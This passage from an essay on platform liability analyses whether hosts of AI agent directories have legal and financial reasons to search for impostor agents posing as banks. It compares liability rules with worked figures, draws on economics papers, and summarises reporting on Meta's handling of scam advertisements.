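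Under strict liability, the host pays every victim who claims, regardless of what it knew. It pays $500,000 if it does not look and $25,000 if it does. Looking therefore saves the host $475,000, which is less than half the cost of looking.

The fourth rule is a duty to verify builders, backed by fines. According to a Reuters article reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff recorded that Taiwan's regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Suppose a host faces that fine for each unverified impostor, verification costs the same $1 million and stops the same 95%, and the regulator finds one impostor in a hundred. The host would expect to pay $1.8 million in fines if it did nothing and $90,000 in fines if it verified.

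| Rule | Host pays if it doesn't look | Host pays if it looks | Saving | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only after a notice | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Liability with reason to know (200 agents) | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 | No |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $25,000 | $475,000 | No |
| Duty to verify, with fines | $1,800,000 | $90,000 | $1,710,000 | Yes |

Strict liability would give the host enough reason to look for impostors if more than about 21% of victims claimed, or if courts awarded each claimant more than about $10,500 for a $5,000 loss. The fines give it enough reason if the regulator finds just six impostors in a thousand.

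The result also depends on the cost of looking. Rodriguez and colleagues tested custom GPTs automatically for just over a cent each, so computing would probably be a small part of the total cost, and engineers, reviewers and appeals would make up the rest. Under strict liability, a host would look if all of this cost it less than $475,000.

A host can also pay for only part of a search. Suppose a plain text search for firms' names costs $100,000 and prevents half the loss. Under strict liability, it saves the host $250,000, so the host pays for it. The rest of the search would cost $900,000 and save the host only another $225,000, so the host does not pay for it, even though it would spare customers $2.25 million. Under the notice rule, the host does not pay for even the text search.

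### When finding an impostor costs more than missing it

The notice rule discourages a host from looking if the host cannot deal with everything it finds. Suppose the host buys the detector but hires too few reviewers, and alerts for 475 real impostors go unread. If a court treats those alerts as knowledge, the host owes $237,500 at the same claim rate. Without the detector, it would have owed nothing.

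Before the Digital Services Act, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz wrote in *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms* (2019) that hosts may refrain from voluntary monitoring under EU law because they would find more illegal material and risk liability for each find. They wanted a "Good Samaritan" clause, under which a host that looks is treated no worse than one that doesn't. In their view, a host that looks but fails to remove everything it finds is still better than one that never looks.

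Lawyers consider the same risk when advising clients. After *Cox*, White & Case told shopping sites to automate their promotion of listings as much as possible, because the ruling may protect a routine process that involves no human knowledge but may not protect an employee who chooses to promote an infringing listing. The firm also advised them to keep answering notices, because a site that suddenly stopped might look as if it intended the infringement. A host that follows this advice will answer complaints but has little reason to let staff browse its directory.

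Three rules reduce the legal disadvantage of looking for impersonation. The first is willful blindness, which applies to a host that suspects impersonation and orders its staff not to search, but usually not to one that never built a detector.

The second is Section 230, under which a host can check and remove agents without losing its protection. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) describes the American approach as exempting platforms that take steps to detect misconduct. That is broadly true of a deceived customer's claim over a builder's listing, but not of the bank's trademark claim, because Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law. Congress has therefore not protected hosts that check for misconduct in the one field where American law makes their knowledge decisive.

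The third is Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, under which a host does not lose its exemption solely because it investigates. It fills only part of the gap in the older EU law, because what the host finds still counts as knowledge, though Lefouili and Madio, writing about the draft, thought it filled the gap. An EU host that looks and promptly removes what it finds is as safe as one that never looked, but it has paid for the search. A host that looks and has a backlog of removals may be less safe than one that never looked.

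### Where the actual laws fall

| Law | What a host risks before anyone complains | Nearest rule in the example |
|---|---|---|
| US contributory trademark liability | Nothing, unless it is willfully blind | Notice |
| The same, if *Cox* extends to trademarks | Nothing, and probably nothing after a complaint | Weaker than notice |
| Direct trademark infringement | Damages or lost profits, if a court finds that the host itself used the name | Strict |
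| US customers' claims over a builder's own words | Usually nothing, because of Section 230 | No liability |
| FTC Act | An order, if it knows impostors are common and skips a cheap check | Reason to know |
| EU hosting exemption | Damages, if it knew facts that would have alerted a diligent company | Notice, or reason to know |
| EU Payment Services Regulation, from about 2028 | Nothing | Notice |
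| Digital Services Act, largest services | A fine for inadequate assessment or safeguards | Fines |
| UK Online Safety Act | A fine for inadequate steps against fraud | Fines |

Under most of the compensation rules, which are in the upper part of the earlier table, the host saves little or nothing by looking. Direct infringement is the exception, and the host is most exposed to it in the unprompted version. The host can reduce that risk by changing how the model behaves, which is much cheaper than searching a directory.

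The claim rate may also be higher when the claimant is a business. One bank with a legal department may sue over forty agents that separately cheated forty customers, none of whom would have gone to court. The Payment Services Regulation would also raise the claim rate in Europe, since banks would refund many victims automatically and then collect from the host. If banks claimed for every loss in the example and did not need to show that the host had ignored a notice, looking would save the host $4.75 million, nearly five times its cost. But the Regulation lets banks claim only after the host has failed to act on what it knew, so it gives the host a strong reason to answer notices quickly but no reason to look. Dropping that condition would in effect make hosts monitor everything they store, which Article 8 of the Digital Services Act is meant to prevent.

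Fines depend on how the regulator counts breaches. Taiwan threatened a fine for each advertisement, so every impostor the company missed would have added to the total. The European and British duties apply to the host's system as a whole. A host that writes a respectable risk assessment and runs a modest filter may avoid the fine without finding many more impostors, so the amount it would save by improving detection is hard to estimate and may be small.

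### When economists favour making the host pay

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that connects safe and harmful firms with users. The platform charges firms for each interaction with a user and can pay for audits that find and block some of the harmful firms. If the harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, the platform need not be liable, because the firms' own liability keeps them away. If they cannot pay for all of it, a platform without liability keeps them and does no auditing.

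The host gains by blocking a harmful firm only if *θw* > *p*, where *θ* is the chance that an interaction causes harm, *w* is what the host must then pay and *p* is the price it collects. If a fake help desk is certain to steal $5,000 and one victim in ten claims under strict liability, it costs the host $500 on average. The host is better off removing it if the listing is free, but better off keeping it if the builder pays $600 to promote it.

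Larkmoor's impostors easily meet the first condition for platform liability, since a thief with a false name and a foreign bank account will not pay anybody. In the model, platform liability is unnecessary where users choose whom to deal with, take all the harm into account and can see how hard the platform checks. A customer at a fake help desk chooses to open the agent, but she doesn't know what it is and can't see the host's checks. Larkmoor is harmed too, although it isn't a party to the conversation.

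A host could in principle raise its price instead of auditing, but that works only if the higher price drives the harmful firms away first. A thief who expects to make $5,000 will pay a $50 listing fee that the volunteer with his unofficial guide won't. A fee has more effect when combined with detection. If the thief gets through only 5% of the time, he expects $250 from each listing, so a non-refundable fee above $250 would deter him, but it would still deter the volunteer.

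Hua and Spier conclude that a platform should sometimes pay less than the full uncompensated harm, because full liability can make it audit too much. This depends on counting the harmful firm's profit as a benefit to society, which is reasonable for a careless battery seller but much less so for a thief. If the thief's gain counts for nothing and the listing is free, the same equations imply that the host should pay for the whole loss. Hua and Spier also note that court costs may deter victims with good claims, in which case higher liability may be needed. The one-in-ten claim rate in the example is a simple case of this.

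Liability also makes more sense when the host can detect fraud more cheaply than its victims can. Buiten and colleagues observe that trademark owners can often find infringements themselves and report them, though only the platform can remove them. Larkmoor can search a public directory for its own name, probably for less than the host would spend protecting every firm in the world, so a notice rule is not obviously bad for the listing version. But the bank cannot see the instructions of "Banking Helper", and nobody outside the host can test every agent's model for unprompted claims. In those two versions, the host would receive a notice only after someone had been harmed.

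Lefouili and Madio point out that trademark owners may search less if the host searches more. They also warn that strict rules favour big companies. The cost of building a detector is largely fixed, so a host with only 50 such impostors could prevent only $237,500 of loss by spending the same $1 million. Buiten and colleagues suggest that large platforms share their tools with small ones and that lawmakers consider exempting start-ups.

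A host might also cover the cost of its checks by charging honest builders more. *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, shows that liability can reduce innovation by the brand owners it is meant to protect if an online shopping platform responds by raising its commission. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) still conclude that economics does not justify a broad shield for platforms, because platforms have financial reasons to allow bad actors and can now monitor them automatically. The monitoring argument is stronger for an agent host than for most platforms, because the host already owns or rents a model that can read every builder's instructions.

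### The honest agents a host would remove

A host that pays for missed impostors but not for mistaken removals may stop testing agents and delete anything doubtful. In the earlier example, the directory contained 11,000 unverified agents that named a firm, of which 1,000 were impostors. Suppose the host can block all 11,000 for $50,000. Under strict liability, with one victim in ten claiming, blocking them saves the host $500,000 in claims. Careful testing costs $1 million and saves $475,000, so the host blocks them all.

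Blocking all the agents prevents $5 million of theft but also removes 10,000 honest ones, so the ban does the public more harm than good if each honest agent is worth more than about $500 to its builder and users. At $500 per agent, careful testing would prevent $4.75 million of theft and wrongly remove about 100 honest agents, worth $50,000 in total.

Hua and Spier, by contrast, treat mistaken removals as a reason for more liability. In their model, the platform loses revenue from each safe firm it blocks, so it audits too little. That fits a marketplace that earns commission on every seller. But the operator of a free directory loses almost nothing by deleting the volunteer's guide, so excessive removal is the more realistic worry for an agent host.

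Buiten and colleagues would have the platform tell the builder before removing an item and consider the reply, where that is practical and proportionate. They would allow immediate removal only for manifest, serious crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which excludes card theft. But a fake bank could keep stealing while the host and builder correspond, so it would be better to let the host suspend such an agent first and hear the builder quickly afterwards. The Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give reasons for a removal and larger platforms to offer a free complaint procedure. These rules place a small burden on a host that removes an agent by mistake.

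American law does little to discourage mistaken removals, because Section 230(c)(2) makes it hard for the volunteer to sue. Lefouili and Madio expect over-removal especially where a lawsuit over a wrongful removal is very unlikely, and they want platforms to publish figures on removals and on how they handle complaints about them.

A negligence rule, which Buiten and colleagues prefer to strict liability, would also help because a court would judge the host by whether it searched with reasonable care. A host that tested its directory properly would owe nothing for the 50 impostors it missed, so it would gain nothing by deleting 10,000 honest agents to be certain of catching them. But the court would have to decide what counts as a proper test, and no regulator has published a standard for agent directories.

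### What Meta did about scam advertisements

The best evidence of how a large platform decides whether looking is worthwhile concerns advertisements. Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

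According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried higher legal risk, including those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure, and this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Another document listed expected penalties of up to $1 billion. In the formula, *F* was too small to outweigh the revenue Meta would give up, which is part of *C*.

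Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. That threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one alone. For an agent that would steal $5,000, the same threshold would mean valuing the volunteer's guide at $95,000. When the software was less certain, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win its advertising auctions. Hua and Spier exclude such surcharges from their model because a platform that can charge detected bad actors more has a stronger reason to keep them.

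According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue. The limit was about $135 million in the first half of 2025, roughly 4% of what the riskiest scam advertisements brought in over six months. Safety staff estimated in 2023 that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

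Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view", and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the surcharge had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. According to Stone, user reports of scam advertisements fell by 58% in 18 months, and Meta removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. He denied that the company acts only when forced. The documents show that Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 5.8% by 2027.

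Verification is the clearest example of how the law can change the calculation. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, or as much as $7.9 billion more on 2024 figures. The company decided to verify only where lawmakers required it. One internal analysis estimated that possible European and British rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses would cost it up to $9.3 billion. These estimates come from different documents and are all upper limits or approximations, but liability in those markets alone would have cost nearly as much as verifying advertisers worldwide.

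In Taiwan, Meta's staff calculated that the threatened fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry says that scam advertisements involving impersonation then fell by 94%, Carrier Management reports. In Meta's tests, verification reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. Taiwan had also introduced a scanning system and a public reporting portal, so the ministry's figure doesn't measure the effect of verification alone. The actual fines in 2025 were only about $590,000 for four violations, which suggests that the threat of fines influenced Meta more than the fines themselves.

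Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often and so recovered much of the lost revenue. A builder blocked by one country's rules could likewise keep running a fake help desk for customers everywhere else.

The host of a free agent directory earns little from "Larkmoor Bank Support", and every conversation uses its computing power, so unlike Meta's advertising business it has no $7 billion a year to protect. It is more likely to fail by spending nothing on impersonation, because the problem costs it nothing. Once it sells promotion for agents, as Meta sells advertisements, it also has Meta's reason to keep a doubtful customer.

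### Reputation and paying customers

Even with no legal penalty, a host may look in order to protect its reputation. Buiten and colleagues list the ways fraud hurts a platform: users leave or do less there, advertisers and honest sellers go elsewhere, and legislators take an interest. In the example, looking becomes worthwhile under strict liability if the host expects to lose another $525,000 in profit by doing nothing. Under the notice rule, it must expect to lose the full $1 million.

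Ordinary users probably put little pressure on hosts to prevent impersonation. A customer robbed by a fake Larkmoor agent may blame the bank and never think about the host. Lefouili and Madio add that users of a dominant service often have no alternative. Ratings also help little, because victims discover the fraud after losing their money and the builder can publish again under a new name.

Businesses can put more pressure on the host because they may also be its customers. A bank, for example, may buy the host's AI services for its own staff. Buiten and colleagues cite the German shoemaker Birkenstock, which stopped selling through Amazon in 2018 over counterfeits. According to Meta's documents, the company responded to similar pressure in 2022, when it directed staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities and major brands because those scams risked upsetting advertisers and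 public figures. The priority did not last, and by the first half of 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about brand rights.

A host may also earn money by selling protection. Meta charges businesses up to $349.99 a month for a programme that includes a verified badge and protection against impersonation, and its managers feared that verifying every advertiser would reduce that income. An agent host that sold "official" badges to banks would have the same reason not to protect every firm for free.

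Regulators can press a host too, but it may respond by cleaning up only what they can see. When Japanese officials used Meta's public advertising library to search for scams, Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Stone said this was not misleading because the company was removing the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. An agent host could similarly search its directory for the names of the largest banks. That would remove "Larkmoor Bank Support" but leave "Banking Helper" running, because officials cannot search an agent's instructions. It would also do little for a small credit union that no regulator thinks to look up and that buys nothing from the host.
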